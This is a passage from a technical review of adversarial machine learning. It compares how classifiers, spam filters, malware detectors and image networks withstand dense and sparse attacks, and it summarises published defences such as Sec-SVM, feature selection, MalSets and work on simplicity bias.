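The notation $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ means a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A model that predicts $y$ from the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

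If an attacker shifts every input by 0.06 against the label, the average of the weak features moves from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the averaging model's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change. Each shift is only 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation, so it would be very hard to notice in any one of them.

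Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the same data with a sparse attacker, who here changes a single feature by 2. Changing the strong feature this way turns +1 into −1, so the model that uses only that feature is always wrong. The averaging model ignores the strong feature, so the attacker has to change a weak one instead. This shifts the average by 0.0002 and lowers accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

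| Attack | Accuracy using the strong feature only | Accuracy using the average of the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.87% |
| Shift every input by 0.01 | 95% | 97.7% |
| Shift every input by 0.03 | 95% | 50% |
| Shift every input by 0.06 | 95% | 0.13% |
| Change any one input by 2 | 0% | 99.86% |

Like model B's, the averaging model's advantage depends on the limit on each change, which is 2 here. An attacker who could lower one weak feature by 600 would defeat the model, but an attacker limited to changes of 2 must alter about 150 weak features to reduce its accuracy to 50%. The advantage depends just as much on the size of the dense shift, since the averaging model is the more accurate of the two only up to a shift of about 0.0136 per input.

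Even a more sophisticated classifier can't have both the averaging model's accuracy and the other model's resistance to dense attacks. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with these numbers, any classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of inputs attacked with a shift of 0.06. The shift makes the weak features of a malicious file look exactly like those of a harmless one. If the file's strong feature still indicates malware, the file is then indistinguishable from an ordinary harmless file whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can therefore label the attacked file correctly only if it mislabels the matching ordinary file. Ordinary files with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with 1% error overall can mislabel at most a fifth of them. Attacked files with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the attacked inputs, and a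 fifth of 95% is 19%.

Ordinary training favours the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that an SVM trained in the usual way on data like these is more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but less than 1% accurate under a shift of $2\eta$. The proof needs slightly stronger weak features, with a mean of at least 0.04 if there are 10,000 of them. If the SVM is instead trained against the worst shift, it learns to use the strong feature and keeps an accuracy of $p$ under any shift smaller than 1.

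The data are artificial, and the trade-off arises because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. If one feature were both perfectly accurate and hard to shift, a model could rely on it alone and be both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training removed that weight. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they included more pixels, accuracy on unaltered images rose and robustness fell.

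### Discarding the weak evidence

A defender can also remove weak evidence from the input before classifying it. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) does this for an SVM that distinguishes 3s from 7s. A filter rewrites each image as a weighted sum of wavelets, which are localised patterns of light and dark, then keeps the 2% with the largest weights and drops the rest. A digit consists of a few strokes, so a few patterns describe it well. A dense attack spreads its changes over all the patterns, so the filter removes most of those changes.

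Without the filter, shifting each pixel by about an eighth of its range reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. With the filter, accuracy was 98.6% on unaltered images, 97.3% against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filter, and 94.6% against an attacker who knew both.

Without a filter, the attack's effect on the score adds up over all $N$ pixels. If the filter keeps $K$ of the $N$ patterns, an attacker who doesn't know about it can move the score by only about $K/N$ as much. An attacker who does know about it can target just the patterns it keeps. This does more damage, but still far less than an attack without the filter when $K$ is small compared with $N$. Marzi and colleagues derived these results for randomly drawn weights, assuming the attack is too weak to change which patterns are largest.

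The informed attacker treated the filter's selection of patterns as fixed, which limits the experiment. An attacker who tried to alter the selection might do more than 4 points of damage. The defence is also designed for dense attacks. Changing a few pixels from black to white would create patterns with large coefficients, which the filter keeps.

In a companion paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) tested the filter on a small neural network that recognised all ten digits, with shifts of a quarter of the range. Accuracy under attack was 84.0% with the filter and 8.9% without it. They computed the attack by treating the network as locally linear, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods.

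### Dense training concentrates attributions

Adversarial training against dense attacks has a similar effect to the filter, because it teaches the model to ignore weak features. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out how this happens in a linear classifier. They centred each feature so that its averages for the two labels are equally far from zero, and defined its strength $a_i$ as the average of $y x_i$. When the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ before each training step, the step changes weight $i$ in proportion to

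$$y x_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

The data push the weight towards the feature's true direction, while the attack pushes it towards zero. Chalasani and colleagues proved that if a feature is independent of the others once the label is known, a positive weight on it shrinks on average whenever the feature's strength $a_i$ is smaller than the attacker's shift $\epsilon$. In the Tsipras example with a shift of 0.06, each weak feature has a strength of 0.03, so its weight shrinks. The strong feature has a strength of $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, so a small weight on it grows.

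The proof does not cover deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues tested those experimentally. For each test example, they used integrated gradients to score the input variables. They then measured how concentrated the scores were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all variables have equal scores and close to 1 when one variable has nearly all the score. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

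| Dataset | Model | Gini increase, adversarial training | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini increase, weight penalty | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (emails) | Linear | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Mushroom (edibility) | Linear | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| MNIST (digits) | Network | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Network | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
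| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Network | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

The two methods had similar effects on the linear models, as we would expect from the dual-norm result in the previous section. In the networks, the penalty barely concentrated the attributions on fewer inputs. A network can still rely on most of its inputs even when many of its weights are zero.

These attributions are indirect evidence about manipulation. They indicate that dense training concentrates integrated gradients attributions on fewer inputs, but Chalasani and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting models were easier to fool by changing a few inputs.

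### Training against both kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can withstand both attacks in the Tsipras example. If the sparse attacker can change one input by 2 and the dense attacker can shift every input by $2\eta$, any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%. This is because the attacks can make a malicious file and a harmless file look the same. The sparse attacker flips the malicious file's strong feature to "harmless" and leaves its weak features indicating "malicious". The dense attacker shifts the harmless file's weak features until they indicate "malicious" and leaves its strong feature at "harmless". Whichever label the classifier then chooses is wrong for one of the files.

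The result depends on the attack budgets, and with smaller ones a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks. Real images also have more than one strong feature. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, the conflict was much milder than in the theorem. They used a dense attack that shifted each number by up to 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ attack with a total budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. An ordinary network scored 0% against each. A network trained against only the dense attack scored 71.0% under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could pick the more harmful of the two for each image. Training on the more harmful attack each time raised the second score to 61.1%. A network trained and tested on the $\ell_1$ attack alone scored 66.2%, which the jointly trained network could have matched if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict.

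An attacker can also rotate or shift the whole picture, which moves the strong feature in the Tsipras example elsewhere. A model can prepare by giving equal weight to every position the strong feature might reach, but *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) points out that the weak features in those positions then dilute the strong feature's effect. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only against dense attacks kept 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between a dense attack and a small rotation or shift. Training against both raised this to 65.7%.

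Progress since 2019 has been slow. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, compared several methods on CIFAR-10 against attackers who could choose an $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attack for each image. With a dense limit of 2/255, its best network kept 59.9% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's method. With a dense limit of 8/255 and a larger Euclidean limit, the figures were 37.5% and 35.6%. The best network's accuracy on intact images was also lower in the setting with stronger attacks, at 74.9% compared with 87.1%.

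An $\ell_1$ budget does not force an attack to be sparse, so these tests provide little evidence about attackers who completely rewrite a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested that case in November 2026. When the attacker could change 20 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, five networks trained against dense $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept between 3% and 9% accuracy, while two trained against sparse attacks kept 35% and 58%. The training methods for those two come from *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which got the best results by letting the attacker change six times as many pixels in training as in the test. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* explains that this kind of training takes a lot of computation because finding a strong sparse attack takes more steps than finding a dense one.

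Training against dense attacks gave little protection against sparse ones, but it didn't make the networks more vulnerable to them than ordinary training does. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 0.1% accuracy after an attacker changed 10 pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, an ordinary network kept 3% when the attacker controlled 50 of about 50,000 pixels. Three networks trained against dense attacks kept 4% to 8%, and a fourth, with a different architecture, kept 26%. The averaging model in the Tsipras example fails under dense attacks and withstands sparse ones, but ordinary image networks fail under both. The example therefore explains how a network can be vulnerable to dense attacks, but it doesn't imply that the same network is safe from sparse ones.

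A claim that a model is easy to manipulate because it relies on few features, or on many, should state how many features the model uses, how strong each one is, how many inputs the attacker can change, and by how much. Small differences in these numbers can reverse the conclusion. In the Tsipras example, the 10,000 weak features are better than the single strong feature if the attacker can shift each input by 0.01, but at 0.02 their accuracy is 84% and the strong feature is better.

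## Experiments on spam and malware detectors

Spammers and malware authors usually prefer to change few inputs, because each change can spoil the message or break the program. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed how to get spam past a filter by adding a few "good words" typical of legitimate email (cited in Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, *More Is Never Less*, 2026). If the theory is right, a filter that spreads its weight evenly across words should force the attacker to change more of them.

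### Five penalties on spam and PDF files

Demontis and colleagues tested this with five SVMs that differed only in the penalty on their weights. Three used familiar penalties on the Euclidean norm, the largest absolute weight, and the sum of the absolute weights. The other two combined that sum with a second term, which was the squared Euclidean norm for the elastic net and the largest absolute weight for the octagonal penalty.

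The emails came from the TREC 2007 collection, which has about 25,000 legitimate messages and 50,000 spam messages. The spam filters checked for 200 informative words, and the simulated spammer could add or remove any of them. The malware dataset had about 5,500 harmless and 6,000 malicious PDF files. The malware detectors used the counts of 114 keywords as features, where each keyword stands for an action, such as opening another document stored inside the file. The attacker could only add keywords, up to the highest count of each in the training data. In both experiments, the attacker knew the model's weights.

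On both datasets, the SVM with the penalty on the largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features, as the theory predicts for a sparse attack. Demontis and colleagues also altered a handwritten 9 to make the models classify it as an 8. The largest-weight and octagonal penalties protected better against sparse changes, while the standard SVM and the elastic net did better against dense ones. This reversal also fits the theory, but it is only an illustration because it comes from a single digit.

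The octagonal penalty is a compromise for devices such as phones, where a model that uses every feature takes more time and memory. It is

$$(1-\rho)\lVert w \rVert_1 + \rho \lVert w \rVert_\infty$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the penalty were only on the largest weight, any smaller weight would be free, and training would have no reason to set useless weights to zero. The first term charges for every weight, so those that barely improve accuracy disappear. The second stops any of the others from growing large. In the experiments, this produced much sparser models with reasonable security, and raising $\rho$ trades sparsity for more security.

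On the PDF data, evenness ranked the models wrongly because it doesn't account for the direction in which an attacker can change an input. The octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was harder to evade. Two invented detectors with four keywords each show how this can happen. The first has weights of 4, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so its evenness is $6/(4 \times 4)$, or about 0.38. The second has weights of 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, so its evenness is 1. Adding a keyword with a negative weight lowers the first detector's score by 0.5 and the second's by 1.5, so the more even detector is easier to manipulate.

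Evenness can also fail to predict how hard a filter is to evade when the attacker can both add and remove words. For *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in a journal in 2016), Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 linear spam filters on 200 emails each. They compared each filter's evenness (calculated by a slightly different formula) with the average number of words a spammer had to change to evade it, and found almost no correlation. They suggest that evenness fails because it is calculated from the weights alone, without the data. A filter with even weights is still easy to evade if its margins are small. The correlation may also be low because filters trained in the same way differ little in evenness, whereas Demontis and colleagues deliberately compared penalties that spread the weight differently.

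### Selecting fewer features

Engineers often discard all but the most predictive features before training, which saves computation and reduces overfitting but makes the model rely on fewer inputs. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik tested how this affects security in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. They used emails from the Enron company, half of them spam, and kept the 5 to 1,000 words, out of a pool of 3,000, whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. They then trained four kinds of classifier, including a linear SVM and a neural network. The simulated spammer couldn't see the weights but could send a limited number of test messages, and gave up if evasion required too many changes.

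Without an attacker, using more words as inputs typically reduced the filter's error only up to a point. The best number of words tended to be higher when there was an attacker, so an engineer who tested the filter without one would choose too few. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the remaining error.

Counting changed features can also overstate the spammer's effort. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features, but the message stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik therefore grouped interchangeable features into classes and counted a swap within a class as no effort. In their experiments, the classes contained spellings that differed by up to two letters, so the results apply more to misspellings than to synonyms. These swaps could raise the detector's error further, particularly when the classes were large.

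Their simplest remedy was to give the model one feature per class, recording whether any member of the class is present. This made the filters significantly harder to evade, even though they used fewer features. Extra features protect a model only if the attacker has to change them separately. Twenty spellings of a word count as twenty features, but a message usually contains only one, so the spammer has only one to change.

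Zhang and colleagues instead built the attacker into the selection of features. One version of their method adds a feature at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest value of

$$G + \lambda S$$

where $G$ is the accuracy on unaltered data, $S$ is the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade the model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Calculating $S$ means training a model and simulating attacks on it for every candidate feature. This is slow, but it only has to happen before the model goes into use.

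They tested the method on TREC 2007 spam, choosing 100 to 400 words from a list of 500. The resulting filters were about as accurate on unaltered mail as those with conventionally selected words. They also caught significantly more altered spam, both when the spammer knew the weights and when the spammer had only a substitute filter trained on 500 emails. Changing up to 20 words could still be enough to evade the filter almost every time.

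For PDF files, the method started with all 114 keywords and removed them one at a time. Its advantage was less certain here, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the model. The method mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. This choice protected against keywords added by an attacker, which the number of features alone would not have done.

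### Bounded weights on Drebin

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested even weights on a larger scale with the Android detector Drebin. Their dataset had 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. They kept the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between the two groups and trained on 30,000 apps at a time. Their method, Sec-SVM, is an ordinary SVM with a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

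$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

Whenever a training step pushes a weight past a limit, the algorithm moves it back to that limit. A defender could set wider limits for features that are hard to change, but the experiments used the same upper and lower limits for every feature. The researchers tried limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in each direction and chose the pair that gave the best detection, with a small bonus for detection under simulated attack.

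The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it mislabelled 1% of harmless apps. An attacker who knew the weights reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The same reduction took 15 changes against Sec-SVM. They describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although these figures give a factor of 7.5. On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

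The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the most damaging single change moved the ordinary SVM's score five times as far as Sec-SVM's. A third detector averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. Its largest weight was about 1, and it was also much less resistant to attack than Sec-SVM.

When attacking the ordinary SVM, attackers most often added a call that reads the body of a text message. Adding it made the model more likely to classify an app as harmless, even though the call sounds suspicious. Only 2.4% of the malware already contained it. Attackers hardly ever added the call against Sec-SVM, because its weight was too small to make the change worthwhile.

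Sec-SVM also pushed attackers towards harder changes. The selected weight limits allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, so removing suspicious features lowered the score more than adding harmless features did. For example, hiding a system call requires encryption, which may add other suspicious calls, and a mistake can crash the app.

Demontis and colleagues altered the lists of features that Drebin reads and didn't build working apps, so their experiment gives only a rough idea of the effort a real attack would take. They also acknowledged that no choice of weights can help after enough changes, because the features of a malicious app then look almost the same as those of a harmless one. The only remedy at that point is to find features that are harder to manipulate.

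### Absolute and relative changes

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, argue that comparisons like these are unfair to small models. Changing three features is a large alteration if a model has ten and a tiny one if it has 1,000. They therefore divide the smallest successful change by a factor that depends on the number of features $f$:

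$$\Gamma_p = \frac{\Gamma_{\min}}{f^{1/p}}$$

Here $p$ is 1 for total change and 2 for Euclidean distance. For a cap on each input, the divisor is 1 and the measure stays the same.

They trained logistic regression models with a penalty on the sum of the weights, which removes features during training. The datasets were handwritten 7s and 9s, ransomware described by 232 counts of system calls, and malicious PDF files. On the digits, a model with all 784 pixels needed about three times as much total change as a model with ten, so the absolute measure favoured the larger model. After division, the order reversed, and the ten-pixel model needed four times as much relative change. (The two figures don't fit together, because a threefold difference should become a factor of about 26 in the other direction after division. The order is the same either way.)

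The ten-pixel model also needed a ten times larger shift when the attacker could change every pixel. This result doesn't depend on the division, and it agrees with the theory of dense attacks. The dispute is therefore about sparse attacks, for which the two measures give opposite results.

Suppose a spammer can evade a ten-word filter by changing three words and a 200-word filter by changing 15. The larger filter forces the spammer to change five times as many words, although the smaller one looks four times as secure when changes are measured as a share of the filter's words (30% versus 7.5%). The absolute number of changes is the better measure of how easily someone can manipulate a model, because the drawbacks for the attacker, such as a less persuasive message or a higher risk that the malware crashes, depend on that number and not on how many features the model reads. *DeepTrust* (2025)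 describes a 2025 malware detection contest that also scored detectors against increasing amounts of manipulation.

Relative change could still matter if the defender has a second system that looks for unusual inputs. Bao and colleagues argue that it does matter, because the statistical difference between attacked and ordinary inputs grew as they removed features. But the difference between two sets of ordinary inputs grew at about the same rate. The first difference remained 10 to 100 times the second regardless of the number of features, so attacks on small models may not have stood out much more clearly from normal variation. A second system also doesn't have to use the same reduced set of features. If it examines all 784 pixels, altering three of them is a small change even when the classifier uses only ten.

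Small models are also less accurate. On the digits, the ten-pixel model had five times the security score of the full one, averaged over three kinds of attack, but was about 4.5% less accurate. On ransomware, the ten-feature model had about 3.5 times the score of the full one but was 6% less accurate. These scores use the relative measure, so they don't show that an attacker who alters only a few features would need more changes to fool a small model.

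### Attacks that keep files and apps working

Most of the attacks described so far changed the numbers a detector takes as input, and some of those changes may be impossible in a real file. In *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the difference between such attacks and attacks that change real files, using four PDF malware detectors. To change real files, they used EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF. It runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that the file is still malicious, and uses the detector's scores to guide the search.

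Retraining two of the detectors against simulated changes to their features didn't protect them adequately from EvadeML. The simulated attacker could alter what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which hardly ever change in working attacks. When the researchers prevented the simulated attacker from altering conserved features, retraining worked almost as well as training on EvadeML's own files. A defender who knows which features are conserved can therefore rely on them more heavily.

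Tong and colleagues also found that PDFRate, a detector that uses measurements and keyword counts, became robust to EvadeML when they recorded its features only as yes-or-no values. This is probably because an attacker can keep raising a keyword count by adding the same keyword again, but can change a yes-or-no feature only once.

Recent work on Android suggests that spreading weight evenly across features offers little protection against a capable attacker. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (*REPLICANT*, 2026) evaded detectors by transplanting fragments of code from harmless apps into malware, which adds features and leaves the malicious code in place. The attacker could submit each app up to 20 times and saw only whether it was classified as malicious. To choose fragments, the attacker practised on a substitute detector of the same type, trained on other apps. The table gives the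 share of malware that evaded detection, averaged over three sets of features.

| How the attacker chose code to add | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT, a strategy learned by trial and error | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| APG, the fragment with the largest effect on the substitute's score | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| EvadeDroid, random fragments, keeping those that lower the substitute's score | 84.0% | 73.5% |
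| Random choice | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| AdvDroidZero, a tree search guided by the substitute's score | 73.5% | 53.6% |

Sec-SVM let through about 20 percentage points less malware when the attacker chose fragments at random, but hardly any less under the two strongest attacks. This is compatible with the earlier Drebin experiment, which measured how many features an attacker had to change. McFadden and colleagues measured how often the attacker succeeded, and one fragment can add several features at once. Spreading weight evenly across features can force an attacker to make more changes, but it doesn't prevent evasion if the attacker is able to make them.

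Herzog and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from adding up evidence for and against malware. As long as some features lower the malware score, an attacker can try to add enough of them to outweigh the malicious ones. Spreading the weight evenly makes each addition less effective but doesn't limit how many the attacker can make. The problem also affects many neural networks, because their first layer adds up a set of weights for every feature in the app.

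Their detector, MalSets, works differently. It converts each feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small network turns into another list. The detector then keeps only the largest value in each position across all of the app's features. If $r(S)$ is the resulting list for an app with features $S$, adding features $o$ can raise its entries but never lower them:

$$r(S \cup o) \ge r(S)$$

The final score is a weighted sum of these entries with non-negative weights, so no addition can lower it, even if the attacker knows the whole model. In tests with five attacks that inserted up to 100 code fragments per app, none of the malware that MalSets had previously detected evaded detection.

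This property, called monotonicity, has a drawback, because the detector can't count harmless features in an app's favour. Herzog and colleagues report that an earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate. They also report that MalSets matches the best existing detectors on unaltered apps and has the best balance of missed malware and false alarms under attack.

MalSets also shows that relying on a few features does not always make a model vulnerable to sparse attacks. A single feature sets the value in each position, so a decision may depend on only a few features, but an attacker who can only add features gains nothing from knowing which ones they are. An attacker who could remove or disguise those features might still lower the score, but Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks.

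## Why neural networks settle on a few simple features, and how attackers use them

Engineers can make a linear classifier rely on few inputs by penalising the sum of its weights' absolute values or by discarding features before training. Neural networks often rely on few features without either step. Their tendency to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones is called *simplicity bias*. Researchers first used it to explain why networks do well on new data even though they are large enough to memorise random labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same bias can make a network easy to manipulate.

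### One simple feature among many harder ones

A classifier that tells white swans from bears could use colour, which works except on polar bears, or shape, which is more reliable but needs a more complicated rule. To study this choice, Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. They counted a feature as simpler if the best rule for it needs fewer straight pieces. The simple feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one label and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold at zero separates the labels. The values of each harder feature fall into five bands with alternating labels, so no single threshold works.

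The main dataset had one simple feature and 49 harder ones. To find out which features a network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset. This keeps the feature's distribution but breaks its connection with the label. The network depends on the feature if its predictions become no better than guessing, and ignores it if they don't change.

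Randomising the simple feature reduced all three types of network to guessing. Randomising the other 49 features together left the predictions unchanged and the scores essentially the same. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the rest, so the harder features were learnable. A wide network still used only the simple feature when there were 249 harder ones.

The result was the same with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or a truck at the bottom. The digit and the vehicle always indicated the same label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

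Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. In another test, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the harder features still allowed perfect accuracy. The networks reached about 95% and fell to 50% when the noisy feature was randomised, which shows that they relied on it alone. Their reliance was more extreme than that of the networks Hermann and colleagues studied, described earlier, which relied too heavily on the less predictive of two features.

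Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one simple feature, one feature with three bands, and many inputs of pure noise. With $d$ inputs in total, training gives the simple feature roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the weight of the banded one.

All this evidence comes from data built to test for simplicity bias. Researchers used such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, according to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proposes a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those used in practice.

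### Small margins and universal perturbations

In the artificial data, subtracting 1.1 from the simple feature moves every example with the first label into the range of the second. The attacker doesn't need to look at the example first. A fixed change that works on many inputs is called a *universal perturbation*, and a network that relies on one simple feature is easy to attack this way.

A classifier could instead make a separate prediction from each of the 50 features and average the predictions. An attacker would then have to alter a large share of the features, and the Euclidean size of the smallest successful attack would grow with the square root of the number of features. For the trained networks, the smallest successful attack stays the same size however many features the data contain.

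Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations for their networks and found that more than 99% of the perturbation budget went to the simplest feature in each dataset. On the artificial data, different types of network had essentially the same perturbation. An attacker could therefore compute one on their own model and use it against someone else's.

Shah and colleagues rotated the artificial data at random before training, which turned each feature into a pattern across all 50 input variables. Rotation preserves Euclidean distance, so the change of 1.1 is still enough, but an attacker could typically make it by shifting each input by only about 0.16. A network that relies on one feature can therefore be vulnerable to an attack that spreads small changes across all the inputs.

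This also explains how simplicity bias fits with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where ordinary training favoured thousands of weak features over one strong one. The best rule for each feature is a single threshold, so all the features are equally simple. Simplicity bias limits how complicated each feature is, but a network can still combine many simple ones.

Two common remedies did not remove the bias in these experiments. Combining several independently trained networks helped a little, and adversarial training increased the margin somewhat by making networks combine several simple features, but both methods left all the harder features unused.

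*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) found a related simplification in the weights of networks for images, speech and language. A layer's weights form a matrix that can be split into independent directions of different strengths. During training, the strongest directions grew much faster than the rest. Removing the weaker half from every layer except the last left performance close to the full network's. These directions are not features of the input, so this is only indirect evidence of simplicity bias. Yunis used the finding to train networks on more diverse features, which overcame spurious correlations in simple settings. In language modelling, however, groups of networks trained to differ did no better than groups that differed only by chance.

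### Changing the bias in larger image models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested more realistic models. They further trained three versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Two were ResNets, a standard type of image network, and the third was a vision transformer. They adjusted the models' simplicity bias by smoothing the ResNets' activation functions and rescaling signals between the transformer's layers.

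Simplicity bias is measured here as a network's sensitivity to coarse patterns divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. For ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.4 across the four settings below. The dense attack, projected gradient descent, uses the model's gradient and can shift each pixel value by up to 0.03. The other attack, Pixle, rearranges pixels and uses only the model's output scores. It is closer to a sparse attack because it can change some pixels a lot and leave others unchanged.

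| Accuracy under attack | Least bias | Second setting | Third setting | Most bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, dense attack | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101, dense attack | 33.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 22.7% |
| Transformer, dense attack | 32.5% | 22.6% | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| ResNet-50, Pixle | 15.6% | 17.8% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-101, Pixle | 17.9% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| Transformer, Pixle | 90.6% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 90.6% |

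Less simplicity bias generally helped against the dense attack and most of the other gradient-based attacks tested. The results for Pixle, which rearranges pixels, show no clear trend. The least biased setting was never the best, but the most biased ResNets did worst, so the table doesn't suggest that simplicity bias protects against this attack.

The gradient-based results are also less certain than they look. Smoothing a network's activation functions may give an attacker more useful gradients, which would lower accuracy under attack regardless of which features the network uses. The results also depended heavily on the attack settings. An attack closely related to projected gradient descent, with the same limit on each number, left the least biased ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy instead of 41%.

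Reducing the bias came with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. The more biased ResNet-50 averaged 92.1% on three CIFAR-10 test sets, compared with 90.7% for the least biased. Attacks prepared on the most biased ResNets also worked better on the other ResNet, by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The effect is small, but it is consistent with Shah and colleagues' view that different networks share the same simple features.

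### Predictive but brittle features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that tiny changes to an image can reverse a model's decision because they manipulate patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. Many researchers had previously treated the resulting errors as quirks of networks or of limited training data.

They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label $y$, and robust if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ the attacker can make:

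$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive. A feature can be useful but not robust. For example, the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues predict the label, but a small shift reverses their correlation with it.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, chose another label, say "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat", then trained a new network on the full set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

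The new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing, so the small changes must have contained useful information. In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so every altered dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned what people see in those pictures would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small changes.

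Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the random version has a weakness, because the alterations may also have added a little visible evidence for the new label. A follow-up analysis found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from that evidence. In the second version, visible evidence points to the wrong answer, so it can't explain the result.

Networks with different designs pick up similar brittle features, which would explain why an attack on one often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the second dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that had learned more from this dataset.

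It is debatable whether these features are spurious. They predict the label in new photographs from the same source, but nobody can say what they depict, or therefore whether they are meaningfully connected to the task. Either way, an attacker can reverse them with changes too small to see.

### Attacks that do not use brittle features

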